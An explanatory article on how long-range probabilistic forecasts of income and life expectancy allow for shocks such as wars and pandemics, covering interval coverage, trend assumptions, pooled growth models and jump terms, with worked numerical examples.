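# Shocks in long-range probabilistic forecasts: allowing for them in advance and revising after they arrive

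## What a long-range forecast interval promises and what counts as a shock

A long-range probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the values that a quantity, such as a country's population, life expectancy or average income, could take decades from now. Governments use these forecasts to plan pensions, hospitals and public debt, and insurers use them to price annuities. Forecasters usually extend the historical trend and put a range around it. But pandemics, wars and economic collapses break trends, and nobody can predict when the next one will happen. Forecasters can allow for such shocks in advance by widening the range, and can revise the forecast after one happens.

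Many published forecast ranges come without a stated probability. The official Norwegian forecast of 2018 put the country's population in 2060 at 6.5 million if current trends continued, with a low variant of 5.8 million and a high one of 7.8 million. Keilman and Mazzuco (2020), in the introduction to a book on demographic forecasting, point out that nobody knows whether the chance of landing between those two figures is 30, 60 or 90%. The range is therefore of little use to a planner deciding how much spare room a pension system needs. In 2014 the United Nations Population Division issued the first official population forecasts with probabilities for every country, and the statistical agencies of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Italy also attach probabilities to theirs.

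### An example to carry along

A forecaster has 100 years of data on income per person in an imaginary country and wants to predict it 50 years from now. Economists usually measure income in log points (100 times its natural logarithm) so that equal percentage changes become equal steps. A rise of 2 log points is about 2%, and a rise of 100 log points multiplies income by 2.72.

Suppose growth has averaged 2 points a year, close to the rate that Hendry and Mizon's *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* gives for the OECD countries today. Suppose its standard deviation is also 2 points, so that growth is between 0 and 4 points in about two years out of three. The central forecast for year 50 is then 100 points above today's income. An income of $40,000 becomes about $109,000, not counting inflation.

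### What the interval promises

A forecast distribution assigns a probability to each range of possible values. If the yearly deviations in the example are normally distributed and their effects are permanent, the distribution for year 50 is also normal, centred on 100 points, with a standard deviation of 2 times the square root of 50, or about 14 points.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here the 90% interval runs from about 77 to 123 points, or from 2.2 to 3.4 times today's income.

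Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. A single forecast for year 50 either hits or misses, so measuring coverage requires many forecasts. If forecasters issued 90% intervals for 100 separate countries, about 90 of the outcomes should fall inside. Keilman and Mazzuco pass on a wording that explains this to lay readers: "In 80 out of 100 situations with a forecast like this". They also describe a check by Raftery and colleagues, who fitted a population model to data for 1950–1990 and compared its 80% and 95% intervals with what happened in 159 countries over the next twenty years. Coverage was close to 80% and 95%. But the outcomes all came from the same two decades, and neighbouring countries often do well or badly at the same time, so the 159 countries provide much less evidence than 159 independent trials would.

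Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across the whole distribution, not only at one interval. It is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) imagine one weather forecaster who knows the present state of the atmosphere and another who issues the local long-run record as the forecast every day. In their example, 90% of outcomes fall inside both forecasters' 90% intervals, but the first forecaster's intervals are about 30% narrower. Statisticians call narrower forecasts sharper. Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, which rules out reaching the stated coverage just by widening the intervals.

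Susmann and Alkema (2024), in *Flexibly Modeling Shocks to Demographic and Health Indicators with Bayesian Shrinkage Priors*, fitted two versions of a model of male life expectancy to data up to 2005–2010 and predicted the 2015–2020 value for 121 countries. One version treated every fluctuation as ordinary noise. Its 80% intervals were 7.60 years wide on average and contained 96.7% of outcomes. The other version had a separate term for rare shocks. Its intervals averaged 3.11 years wide and contained 75.2% of outcomes, which is closer to the stated 80%. However, the test covers a single five-year period and excludes deaths from COVID-19, so it cannot show how well the narrower intervals would perform in a period with a severe shock.

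### Where the uncertainty comes from

The statistician Rob Hyndman, in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast from a time-series model. In the example they look like this:

- **Yearly noise.** Growth misses its average by about 2 points in a typical year, and the misses add up. This is the only source behind the 77-to-123 interval.
- **Parameters from limited data.** A hundred years of such noisy growth fix the average only to within about 0.2 points a year, which over 50 years becomes 10 points of income.
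- **The choice of model.** The same century of data may fit a model in which income returns to a fixed trend line after a recession about as well as one in which it never does, and the two imply very different ranges for year 50.
- **Events unlike any in the sample.** The calculation takes for granted that the process that produced the past century will also produce the next fifty years.

A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), adds errors in measuring the starting point, which matter for income because agencies revise income figures for years.

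Most published intervals leave out some of this uncertainty. Hyndman and co-workers tested exponential smoothing, a common family of forecasting models, on data the models had not seen, and found that intervals labelled 95% contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, likewise found that models tend to predict new data worse than their fit to the old data would suggest. More data would improve the parameter estimates and sometimes the choice of model, but would help with unprecedented events only if the extra data happened to contain one.

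### What counts as a shock, and the marks it leaves

A shock is a sudden change much larger than the usual year-to-year variation of a series. Any threshold is a matter of judgement. Susmann and Alkema set it at twice the standard deviation of ordinary fluctuations. For male life expectancy, this comes to 1.64 years in a five-year period, and they found 38 five-year periods, in 22 countries, that almost certainly exceeded it.

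The same line would be too low if applied directly to yearly income growth. It would flag any year with growth below −2 or above 6 points, and the normal curve alone produces four or five such years in a century. Susmann and Alkema avoid this by estimating the shock separately from the noise. The example uses a fall that nobody would call noise, 10 points below the expected path, so that growth that year is −8. The normal curve would produce a fall of that size, five standard deviations, about once in 3.5 million years.

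The effect on year 50 depends on what happens after the fall. A series can return to its old path (a spike), keep its old growth rate on a permanently lower or higher path (a level shift), permanently change its growth rate (a trend break), or keep its average growth but become more or less erratic (a change in volatility). The table shows each case for an event in year 1, with distances from the old path in log points.

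| Shape | What happens in year 1 | One year later | Ten years later | In year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Income falls 10 points below its path | Back on the path | Back on the path | Back on the path |
| Level shift | Income falls 10 points below its path | 10 below | 10 below | 10 below |
| Trend break | Growth slows from 2 points a year to 1 | 2 below | 11 below | 50 below |
| Change in volatility | Standard deviation of growth doubles to 4 | On the path on average; typical distance 6 instead of 3 | On the path on average; typical distance 13 instead of 7 | On the path on average; typical distance 28 instead of 14 |

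After one year, the spike and the level shift are easy to tell apart. Growth of −8 and then about +12 means the loss is gone, as in a spike, while −8 and then about +2 means it has stayed, as in a level shift. The trend break is nearly invisible at that point, since one ordinary year's noise is 2 points. It is still not certain after ten years, because the gap is only 11 points and eleven years of noise can move income by 7 points. Yet by year 50 the trend break has lowered income by 39% and the level shift by less than 10%, so the most dramatic event can matter least in the long run. A doubling of volatility hardly shows in one year's figure, but it is easy to recognize in eleven growth rates with twice the old scatter.

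Life expectancy has examples of most of these. Susmann and Alkema show that male life expectancy in Bosnia and Herzegovina fell for one five-year period and then returned close to its old level. Hendry and Mizon note that the average age at death in OECD countries has risen by about two days a week since around 1860, apart from a large temporary break during the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. Denmark's life expectancy stagnated from 1980, which a forecaster at the time could have read as a trend break. In Lebanon and Timor-Leste, recovery took several periods, so neither "spike" nor "level shift" describes the early years well.

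Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, handle such in-between cases with a single number, δ, the share of the loss that remains from one year to the next. A loss of size *w* is *w* × δ^*k* after *k* years. A spike has δ = 0 and a level shift has δ = 1. With δ = 0.7, the value Chen and Liu recommend for identifying a temporary change, the 10-point fall is still 7 points after one year and 0.3 points after ten. They also prove that when the shock is the last observation in the series, the estimated effect is the same for all these shapes, so the series alone cannot show which one has occurred.

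Chen and Liu's formula does not cover trend breaks or changes in volatility. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020), a review of how data deviate from their usual pattern, lists these as separate types and notes that a change in volatility can arrive together with a level shift. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, statisticians have classified such events since Fox did so in 1972, partly because ignoring a few aberrant years can bias every coefficient in a model. The same review cites work by Marczak and Proietti, who found that promptly detecting a level shift near the end of a series can improve the forecast.

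### Familiar kinds and unlisted kinds

Some shocks, most clearly wars, are surprising only in their timing. Hendry and Mizon cite the economist Robert Barro's count of 84 falls of more than 10% in consumption per person, across 21 countries and about 150 years, most of them due to war. A forecaster cannot say when the next war will come, but can estimate how often wars happen and how large they typically are, and build both into the range. The same is true of pandemics, since the influenza of 1918 was on record long before COVID-19.

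Other events are of a kind nobody had listed. A forecaster in 1700 with a century of income data would have seen growth of a fraction of one percent a year and had no reason to include an industrial revolution. Hendry and a co-author explain the difference with dice in a short piece for the Oxford Martin School. Three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 tries, and ten in a row once in 60 million. The player knows these odds but not when either run will come. If a cheat has hidden a magnet in the table, the odds have changed and the player's calculation is wrong.

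The division is less clean in real data than with dice, because the forecaster doesn't know the true odds of a war. Hendry and Mizon concede that the probabilities of extreme events are especially hard to estimate, since there are few such events to learn from. But they point out that, by Chebyshev's inequality, an outcome ten or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100 under any distribution with a finite variance. Two independent outcomes of that size in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. A run of very large surprises therefore suggests a shift in the distribution rather than bad luck.

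### Forecasts that assume no shock

Many official forecasts leave out even the familiar kinds of shock on purpose. A no-shock forecast applies only if no new shock occurs, while an unconditional forecast covers whatever happens. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the UK government's official economic and fiscal forecasts. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes its central forecast as conditional on the absence of shocks, good or bad, but also calls shocks "inevitable and often large". The condition had already failed when the March 2026 forecast was published, because energy prices had jumped with the conflict in the Middle East a few days earlier, after the OBR had finalised its figures.

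The condition is a reasonable baseline for comparing policies, but it soon fails as a description of the future. In its 2017 review of fiscal risks, the OBR put the chance of a recession in any five-year period at about one in two and the chance of a financial crisis at about one in four. If successive five-year periods were independent, the chance of fifty years without a recession would be about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of fifty years without a financial crisis would be about 1 in 18.

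Readers lose sight of the condition because people quote the number without the foreword. A wide range makes this worse because it seems to include the bad cases already. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) once projected federal debt in 2048 at 152% of GDP and, by varying four factors together, showed outcomes from about 85% to 248%. It warned that this range left out the risk of a depression, a major war or a catastrophe.

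In the example, suppose for illustration that there is an even chance of one lasting loss of 20 points before year 50. If no loss comes, the interval from 77 to 123 contains the outcome 90% of the time. If the loss comes, the center of the bell curve drops to 80 points and the interval contains the outcome only 59% of the time. A reader who takes the interval as unconditional expects it to contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the actual figure is about 75%, with nearly all the extra misses on the low side.

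A forecast can allow for shocks even when its model has no term for them. If the data include past wars and famines, these inflate the model's estimate of ordinary noise, and the forecast range then allows for shocks without anyone having decided how much. According to Susmann and Alkema, the United Nations' life expectancy model works this way. To get a shock-free projection from their own model, they include a shock term when fitting past data and remove it when projecting the future.

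## How the assumed trend sets the width of the interval

The interval from 77 to 123 points for the imaginary country follows from two assumptions about ordinary years, with no allowance for wars or pandemics. The first is that average growth is always exactly 2 points a year, and the second is that the effects of good and bad years on income are never reversed. Under other assumptions about the trend, the 90% interval for year 50 can be as narrow as 7 points on either side of the central forecast or as wide as 72. By comparison, a severe shock that permanently lowers income by 10 points changes income in year 50 by 10 points.

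### From a fixed line to a wandering drift

About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the half-width of a 90% interval is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the forecast error. The assumed trend determines how large that error can get. Below, *h* is the number of years ahead, σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (2 points) and *T* is the length of the record (100 years).

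Suppose a forecaster assumes that log income follows a fixed straight line rising 2 points a year, and that income in a typical year lies 4 points above or below it. This treats every shock as a spike, because income always returns to the line. Log income *h* years from now is today's position on the line, plus 2*h*, plus one deviation. Only the deviation is uncertain, so the interval's half-width is 1.645 × 4, or about 7 points, for both year 50 and year 200. Income in year 50 would be between 2.5 and 2.9 times today's. If deviations shrink by an eighth each year, the rate that makes yearly growth vary by 2 points, the interval is somewhat narrower for the next few years because the forecaster can see today's deviation.

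In a random walk with drift, next year's income is this year's income plus 2 points plus a random miss. Later years don't reverse a miss, so every shock is a level shift. The error after *h* years is the sum of *h* independent misses. Their variances add, so the error has variance *h*σ² and standard deviation σ√*h*. At year 50 this gives a half-width of 23 points, which produces the 77-to-123 interval. The width doubles when the horizon quadruples.

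This calculation treats the drift as known, but the forecaster has only an estimate of it, with a standard error of σ/√*T* (0.2 points a year), and after *h* years any error in it has grown to *h* times its size. Past noise, which causes the estimation error, is independent of future noise, so the variances add up again:

variance = *h*σ² + *h*²σ²/*T* = *h*σ²(1 + *h*/*T*)

In the example, the variance is 200 + 100 = 300, so the standard deviation is 17.3 points and the half-width is 28. The estimation error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the noise grows only with the square root of the horizon. The two contribute equally to the variance when the horizon is as long as the record.

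The drift may also change. Suppose it takes a random step every year, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and nothing reverses the steps. (The 0.2 of the previous paragraph was the forecaster's uncertainty about a fixed number. Here it is the size of a real yearly change.) A step with *k* years left to run raises or lowers growth in each of those years, so it moves the final level by *k* times its own size. With τ for the standard deviation of the steps,

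variance = *h*σ² + τ²(1² + 2² + … + *h*²)

For year 50 the sum of squares is 42,925. Multiplying it by 0.04 gives a variance of 1,717 from the trend steps, compared with 200 from the yearly noise. The standard deviation is 43.8 points and the interval's half-width is 72 points, so income would be between 1.3 and 5.6 times today's. Each step is a small trend break, a tenth the size of the yearly noise, but together the steps account for 90% of the variance in year 50.

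| Assumed trend | Half-width in year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line, deviations of 4 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Random walk, known drift | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Random walk, drift estimated from 100 years | 11 | 28 | 47 |
| Random walk, drift wandering by 0.2 a year | 12 | 72 | 194 |

At ten years the three random walks give almost the same interval, so a forecaster who has checked only ten-year forecasts has learned very little about which one to use for fifty years ahead.

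### Should the drift wander?

Average growth rates over whole generations have changed a good deal. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, report that income per person in the OECD countries grew by 1.2% a year in 1901–1930, 2.0% in 1931–1960, 2.9% in 1961–1990 and 1.4% in 1991–2017. If yearly noise of 2 points were the only source of variation, 30-year averages would typically differ from their common mean by about 0.4 points, but these four differ by about twice that. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for a wandering drift, because growth before 1946 varied by much more than 2 points a year, so noise alone could explain more of the scatter.

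A forecaster who rejects yearly steps of 0.2 points in the trend growth rate also has to consider smaller ones. If the steps were only 0.05 points, the wandering would make average growth in the two halves of the century differ by about 0.3 points, while plain noise would make it differ by about 0.4. Such a drift would be very hard to detect in a century of data, but it would still raise the interval's half-width from 23 to 29 points in year 50, and from 33 to 58 in year 100.

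The objection to a freely wandering drift is that it produces absurd futures. In the example with steps of 0.2, the 90% interval for year 100 runs from 6 to 394 points, so income per person, now $40,000, would be between $42,000 and $2 million. By year 200 the interval runs from a quarter of today's income to 12,000 times today's income. These figures come from adding up steps that nothing reverses, not from any economic reasoning.

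*Long Run Risk in Stationary Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2022) makes a related criticism of models in which a slow component behaves almost like a random walk. Paths simulated from these models either explode in the very long run or reach extreme values with high probability, so the models are doubtful for the many economic variables that stay within limits, such as the unemployment rate. The paper instead proposes a slow component that always returns to its mean. Even then, a forecaster cannot estimate some of the long-run parameters precisely, however long the series, so the intervals have to be much wider.

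The usual remedy is to let the drift return slowly to a long-run average:

next year's drift = *D* + φ × (this year's drift − *D*) + a random step

Here *D* is the long-run average and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that remains after a year. If φ is below 1, old steps fade and the variance of the drift levels off at τ²/(1 − φ²), whereas at φ = 1 the drift is a random walk. Forecasters have restrained trends in similar ways for decades. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) added a damping parameter to a standard smoothing method to better control how it extrapolates a trend. Statistical software now includes the version with a long-run average. Scott's manual page for one such tool, *add.semilocal.linear.trend*, and the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, both recommend it over a random-walk drift for long horizons because its ranges are often more reasonable.

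The interval narrows more if the drift returns quickly to its long-run value. If half of any gap closes in 20 years (φ = 0.966) and the steps are still 0.2, the half-width falls from 72 to 46 points in year 50 and from 194 to 81 in year 100, when the interval for income would run from 3 to 17 times today's level. If half of the gap takes 100 years to close, the half-width in year 50 is still 65. The speed of return is hard to estimate because a 100-year record contains few complete departures and returns, and perhaps none if a return takes a century.

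### Treating persistence as unknown

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, weigh many trend assumptions against the slow movements in the data instead of choosing one. They forecast the average growth rate over the next *h* years. Multiplying that average by *h* gives the change in the level of income.

They first reduce the series to its average and 12 weighted averages, discarding most of the data and with it the recessions and recoveries. The weights follow cosine waves of different lengths. The longest wave takes twice the length of the record to complete a cycle and the shortest takes a sixth of it, so for the imaginary country the waves run from 200 years down to about 17.

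Keeping only a few weighted averages of the data discards information about short-run movements, but a model that fits those movements well can be badly wrong about the long run, and there are few long-run observations anyway. In a later handbook chapter, *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series* (2019), Müller and Watson point out that 71 years of quarterly US data hold 285 observations but fewer than three separate 25-year periods. Using averages also simplifies the mathematics, because an average of many observations is approximately normally distributed even when the observations are not, provided no single shock dominates it. Rare disasters could violate this condition if they were severe enough to change average growth over the whole horizon.

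The uncertain part is persistence, meaning how long growth stays above or below its average. Müller and Watson describe it with a number *d*. At *d* = 0, departures from the average fade quickly and income behaves like the random walk with an estimated drift. At *d* = 1, growth is a random walk, as with the wandering drift. Between 0 and 1, departures fade very slowly. When *d* is negative, fast growth tends to follow slow growth, so income moves part of the way back towards a fixed line.

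For any given *d*, the interval follows from standard formulas. At *d* = 0 the 90% interval for average growth is the past average plus or minus

*t* × *s* × √(1/*T* + 1/*h*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of growth as estimated from the 12 weighted averages. Multiplying by *h* turns this into *t* × *s* × √(*h*(1 + *h*/*T*)), the same expression as for the random walk with an estimated drift. The one difference is the multiplier *t*, which is 1.78 instead of 1.645 because 12 numbers give only a rough estimate of *s*. In the example, the half-width becomes 31 points instead of 28.

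Müller and Watson start by giving every *d* between −0.4 and 1 the same weight. They then adjust the weights according to how well each value accounts for the slow movements in the series, and average the resulting forecasts. For US growth in income per person since 1947, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, so allowing for unknown persistence hardly changes the 25-year interval, which goes from 0.9–3.0% a year at *d* = 0 to 0.7–3.0%. For US inflation, the best fit is at 0.65, so the interval grows from 1.4–5.7% to between −1.8% and 6.5%.

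These intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time only on average over the values of *d*. For the least favourable value, with a horizon half as long as the record, coverage drops to 81%. Müller and Watson therefore also compute wider intervals that keep coverage at 90% or more whatever the persistence. These also guard against two other patterns. In one, growth returns to its mean so slowly that a whole sample may not show it. In the other, average growth wanders beneath a lot of ordinary noise. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) explains that this second pattern can represent random breaks in the average. For US income per person over 50 years, the 90% interval for average growth widens from 0.8–2.8% a year to between −0.6% and 2.9%. At the low end of the first interval, income in 50 years is about half as high again as today's, while at the low end of the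 wider one it is about a quarter below today's. The upper end barely moves because US growth was slow at the end of the sample and the wider interval allows for it to stay slow.

Müller and Watson defend the width of such ranges, especially for inflation, with the example of Japan, where inflation averaged less than zero over the ten years from 2003 to 2013. They also compare their probabilities with those implied by the prices of contracts that pay out according to inflation. In 2011 the contract prices implied about a 15% chance that US prices would fall over the next ten years and about a 30% chance that inflation would average more than 4%. Müller and Watson's own figures are 11% and 28%. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the contract prices also reflect what buyers will pay for protection.

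The effects of two wrong assumptions about the trend on the interval's width can also cancel out. For growth in income per person over 75 years, Müller and Watson's 80% interval is 1.3–2.5% a year, almost the same as one the CBO published in 2005. The CBO had ignored the error in its estimate of average growth, which made its interval too narrow, and the tendency of US income to move back towards its old path, which made the interval too wide.

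The method still assumes that future volatility will resemble past volatility. The standard deviation of yearly US growth was 7.8% in 1901–1946 and 2.4% in 1947–2014. A forecaster using this method in 1946 would have given a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth over the next 46 years. With the lower volatility of the later period, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Growth actually averaged 2.1%. Müller and Watson suggest that the wide interval looked more sensible in 1946 than it does now, because many forecasters then expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

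Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models, including three of Müller and Watson's, on past data. They found none well calibrated at horizons as long as 50 years, so the choice of method at that range remains open.

### Learning from other countries

If one country's record is too short, a forecaster can add the records of others. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) does this for 113 countries with data from 1900 to 2017. The figures here come from their 2019 working paper, which sets out the model.

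The log of each country's income per person is the sum of a global path and the country's gap from that path. The past global path is close to the average of the OECD countries. Its future growth has a drift that returns slowly to a long-run average, as in the remedy described above. The gaps also shrink over time, often very slowly. Half of a typical country's gap closes in about 230 years, compared with an estimated 410 years for the United States and 70 for Liberia. Countries can also belong to groups whose gaps move together. The groups found in the data included former Soviet-bloc countries and two sets of Asian economies.

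Pooling moves the estimates for a country with a short or erratic record towards what is typical elsewhere, and bends the country's projected path towards the global one. To measure the effect, Müller and colleagues ran the same model on each country's data alone. Most intervals became substantially wider. For many poor countries, the 67% interval then included 50 years of stagnation or collapse. Rapid growth also continued without limit, so the median forecast put South Korea's income per person in 100 years at more than six times that of the United States. For Denmark and Ecuador, pooling made little difference.

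The narrower intervals are reliable only if incomes converge. Silva Lopes (2024), in *Assessing Income Convergence with a Long-Run Forecasting Approach*, objects that a global path shared by all countries imposes convergence on the forecast, although most studies have found little evidence for it. He applied Müller and Watson's interval formula to the income gaps between the United States and 89 other countries, which had about 5.8 billion people in 2018. He found that even in the best case, countries with at least 2.1 billion people in total were very unlikely to catch up by 2100. This is consistent with the pooled model, in which half of a typical gap remains after two centuries. But if some gaps never closed, the pooled forecasts for the poorest countries would be too high, and his result shows that the data would do little to protect a forecaster from this error.

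Even with pooling, the intervals are very wide. For average US growth over the next 50 years, the 67% interval runs from 0.6% to 2.7% a year. That is about 52 points of income on either side of the middle, compared with 43 points, at the same probability, for the imaginary country with freely wandering drift. Over 100 years, the interval is 0.7% to 2.6% a year.

Nearly all of this width comes from the global path, for which the 100-year interval is 0.9–2.7% a year. Over a century, income would rise to 2.5 times its present level at the low end and 15 times at the high end. Adding countries does not narrow the interval much, because all 113 share the same global path. Müller and colleagues assumed that half of any departure in global growth fades in 50 to 150 years. At that speed, 118 years of data cover one or two departures at most.

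Müller and colleagues therefore had to make an assumption about the typical size of the slow departures of global growth from its long-run average. They assumed in advance that it was probably about 1 percentage point, and their estimate after using all the data was almost the same. Halving the assumed size narrows the 100-year interval for global growth to 1.3–2.6% a year, while raising it by half widens the interval to 0.5–2.9%. The low end for income in a century is 3.8 times today's with the smaller size and 1.7 times with the larger. Müller and colleagues consider it a virtue of the model that a forecast for 113 countries depends on a judgement about this one number, and they acknowledge that others might reasonably choose a different value.

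## Adding rare shocks to the model

The ranges so far come from ordinary ups and downs in growth and from uncertainty about the trend. To include wars, pandemics and depressions, a forecaster can add a jump term to the model, a separate part that produces rare, large shocks. The forecaster then simulates thousands of possible futures, some with shocks and some without, and takes the range from all of them.

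### Arrival, size and duration

A jump term specifies the arrival, size and duration of shocks. Arrival is usually a fixed probability that a shock starts in any given year, whatever happened the year before. Size is a distribution of possible losses, or a single figure if the forecaster has nothing better. Duration determines whether the loss disappears at once, fades or is permanent.

In the example, suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a loss of 20 log points, which cuts income by 18%. The chance of at least one such loss in 50 years is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. About 37% of simulated paths contain exactly one loss and 26% two or more.

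The random walk with a drift estimated from 100 years of data had a variance of 300 in year 50, or a standard deviation of 17 points. If the losses are permanent, an average of one will have occurred by then, which lowers the mean from 100 points to 80. The number of losses has a variance of 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98. Each loss is 20 points, so the losses add 0.98 × 20² = 392 to the variance. The total variance is 692, which raises the standard deviation to 26 points.

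The result depends heavily on how long the losses last. The table shows income in year 50 for the same 2% chance of a shock and the same 20-point loss.

| How long each loss lasts | Average loss in year 50 | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump term | 0 | 17.3 | 72 to 128 |
| One year | 0.4 | 17.5 | 71 to 128 |
| Five years | 2 | 18.4 | 67 to 128 |
| Fades by 5% a year | 7 | 19.5 | 60 to 124 |
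| Permanent | 20 | 26.3 | 34 to 120 |

A loss that lasts five years affects year 50 only if it arrives in the last five years, which happens on about 10% of paths. Permanent losses accumulate, and they lower the bottom of the interval by 38 points but the top by only 8, because the shocks in this example only reduce income. At the low end, income in 50 years is 1.4 times today's instead of twice. Whether real losses fade or stay therefore matters more for a 50-year forecast than for a five-year one.

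Letting the size vary widens the range further. If losses average *m* points with a standard deviation of *s*, and one starts with probability *p* each year, permanent losses add

*p*(*m*² + *s*²) − (*pm*)²

to the variance every year. Suppose sizes follow an exponential distribution with the same average of 20 points, so that most losses are smaller than 20 but about one in seven exceeds 40. The standard deviation in year 50 is then 33 points instead of 26. Because the formula squares the size but not the probability, a forecaster who is unsure about both should worry more about the size. Losses four times as frequent and half as large would leave the spread almost unchanged, although they would double the average loss.

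### Why a 90% interval can miss a rare shock

The lower edge of a 90% interval is the value that 5% of paths fall below. As long as fewer than 5% of paths have suffered a loss, ordinary bad paths still determine the edge. The table shows the first five years of the example with permanent losses, in log points relative to today's income.

| Year | Chance of at least one loss so far | Lower edge without a jump term | Lower edge with a jump term |
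|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 4.0% | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.2 | −10.4 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1.3 | −10.6 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.5 | −10.0 |

The lower edge drops by 8 points between years 2 and 3, although the chance of a shock is the same each year. The size of the loss does not affect the edge before year 3. If each loss were 60 points instead of 20, the lower edge in year 2 would still be −2.6.

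The year of the drop depends on which interval the forecaster publishes. It would be the second year with a 95% interval and the sixth with an 80% interval. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would not show clearly in a 90% interval until year 52. Losses that last only one year might never show, because only 2% of paths have one in any given year, even though 64% have at least one over the 50 years.

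Insurers often also report the average outcome over the worst 5% of paths, which avoids this problem. In year 2 of the example, the jump term lowers that average from −1.9 to −13.6, while the lower edge of the interval moves by only 2 points. A forecaster can also state the chance of a shock next to the interval.

The same drop appears in a current actuarial model. In *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, Liu and Zhou (2026) modelled US death rates from 1968 to 2023 for 13 age groups and six groups of causes. They then projected men's life expectancy at age 35 from 2024 to 2040, using 50,000 simulated paths. In the model, the chance of a new pandemic-sized jump is about 1.9% a year. The chance of at least one jump is 3.7% after two years and 5.5% after three, so the lower edge of the 90% interval, which is the 5th percentile, drops in 2026, the third year. Readers of the chart could easily mistake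 this for a prediction that something will happen in 2026.

The 1.9% comes from a single event in 56 years, and Liu and Zhou warn against relying on it. Their standard error is consistent with anything from about 0.3% to 12% a year. They also cannot estimate how much pandemics vary in size from one pandemic, so they set that variation to zero. Every simulated pandemic therefore starts with the same jump in death rates as in 2020.

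### How a pandemic's effects fade

Liu and Zhou's model treats duration in a new way, giving each group of causes its own curve for how the jump develops after the first year. The curve can rise before it falls, unlike a loss that shrinks by a constant percentage. Their estimates imply that, in the group that includes COVID-19, the jump in log death rates was 132% of its 2020 size in 2021, 65% in 2022 and 17% in 2023. For external causes, such as accidents and drug overdoses, the figures were 110%, 98% and 73%. The first group had by far the larger jump, but its death rates had nearly recovered by 2023, while the effect on external causes was still about two-thirds of its peak.

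The assumed duration of shocks also affects their estimated frequency. Liu and Zhou make this point about an earlier model by Goes and colleagues, in which a shock carries over from one year to the next by a fixed rule. If a pandemic does most of its damage in the second year, such a model may count that year as another shock and so overestimate the chance of future shocks.

Liu and Zhou tested the fading by forecasting 2024 death rates from 2023 rates in two ways. One forecast kept what was left of the pandemic's effect unchanged, and the other let it continue to fade. Fading reduced the typical error in log death rates from 0.060 to 0.048 when they weighted errors by number of deaths, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 when they weighted all ages and causes equally. The observed life expectancy at 35 in 2024 was 43.58 years, inside the 90% interval of 42.86 to 43.67.

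This is good evidence that the pandemic's effects were still fading in 2024, but it isn't evidence about the chance or size of the next pandemic, since none began that year and the interval would have been almost the same without new jumps. Beyond 2023, the fading in the model also depends on a curve that Liu and Zhou fitted to only three years of data after the initial jump.

How much jump terms matter depends on what the forecast is for. Liu and Zhou valued two products for 35-year-olds, a life insurance policy that covers the next 30 years and an annuity that pays out from age 65. They scaled both to an average cost of 100. Removing future pandemics from the simulation reduced the standard deviation of the insurance cost from 4.29 to 3.85, but that of the annuity cost only from 1.62 to 1.54. A pandemic kills some policyholders early, which is expensive for a life insurer, but a few pandemic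 years have little effect on how many people survive to collect an annuity.

A permanent change had the opposite effect. Liu and Zhou simulated a medical breakthrough that has a 1% chance of arriving each year and permanently halves cancer deaths. The standard deviation of the annuity cost rose from 1.62 to 2.64, while that of the insurance cost rose only from 4.29 to 4.75. A pension fund that models only disasters will miss favourable shocks like this one, which would cost it the most because its members would live longer.

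### Why separating out shocks made the range narrower

Adding a jump term widened the range in the example, but in Susmann and Alkema's model of male life expectancy it cut the width of the 80% intervals by more than half. Their intervals narrowed because the data already contained wars and famines, which the model without shock terms had treated as ordinary noise.

The equation starts from a country's life expectancy in the previous five-year period, adds an expected gain that depends on the level already reached, subtracts a shock, and adds an ordinary deviation. Each country has a separate shock term for each period, and the term can only lower life expectancy. This creates well over a thousand unknown numbers. Without constraints on them, the model could fit every small dip as a shock.

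Susmann and Alkema put a shrinkage prior on the shock terms. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what a forecaster believes before seeing the data. Theirs puts almost all shocks close to zero. One setting, shared by all the terms, pulls every shock towards zero, and a separate setting for each term lets a few stay large. Ordinary deviations are typically about 0.8 years, so the model treats a dip of half a year as noise. A fall of ten years would be very unlikely as noise, so the model attributes it to a shock.

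This method does not require a list of past crises. The six countries with the largest estimated shocks were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Lebanon, North Korea, South Korea and Timor-Leste, and all six had documented crises in the periods concerned. The method also allows a crisis to have any shape, since one that lasts three periods uses three terms.

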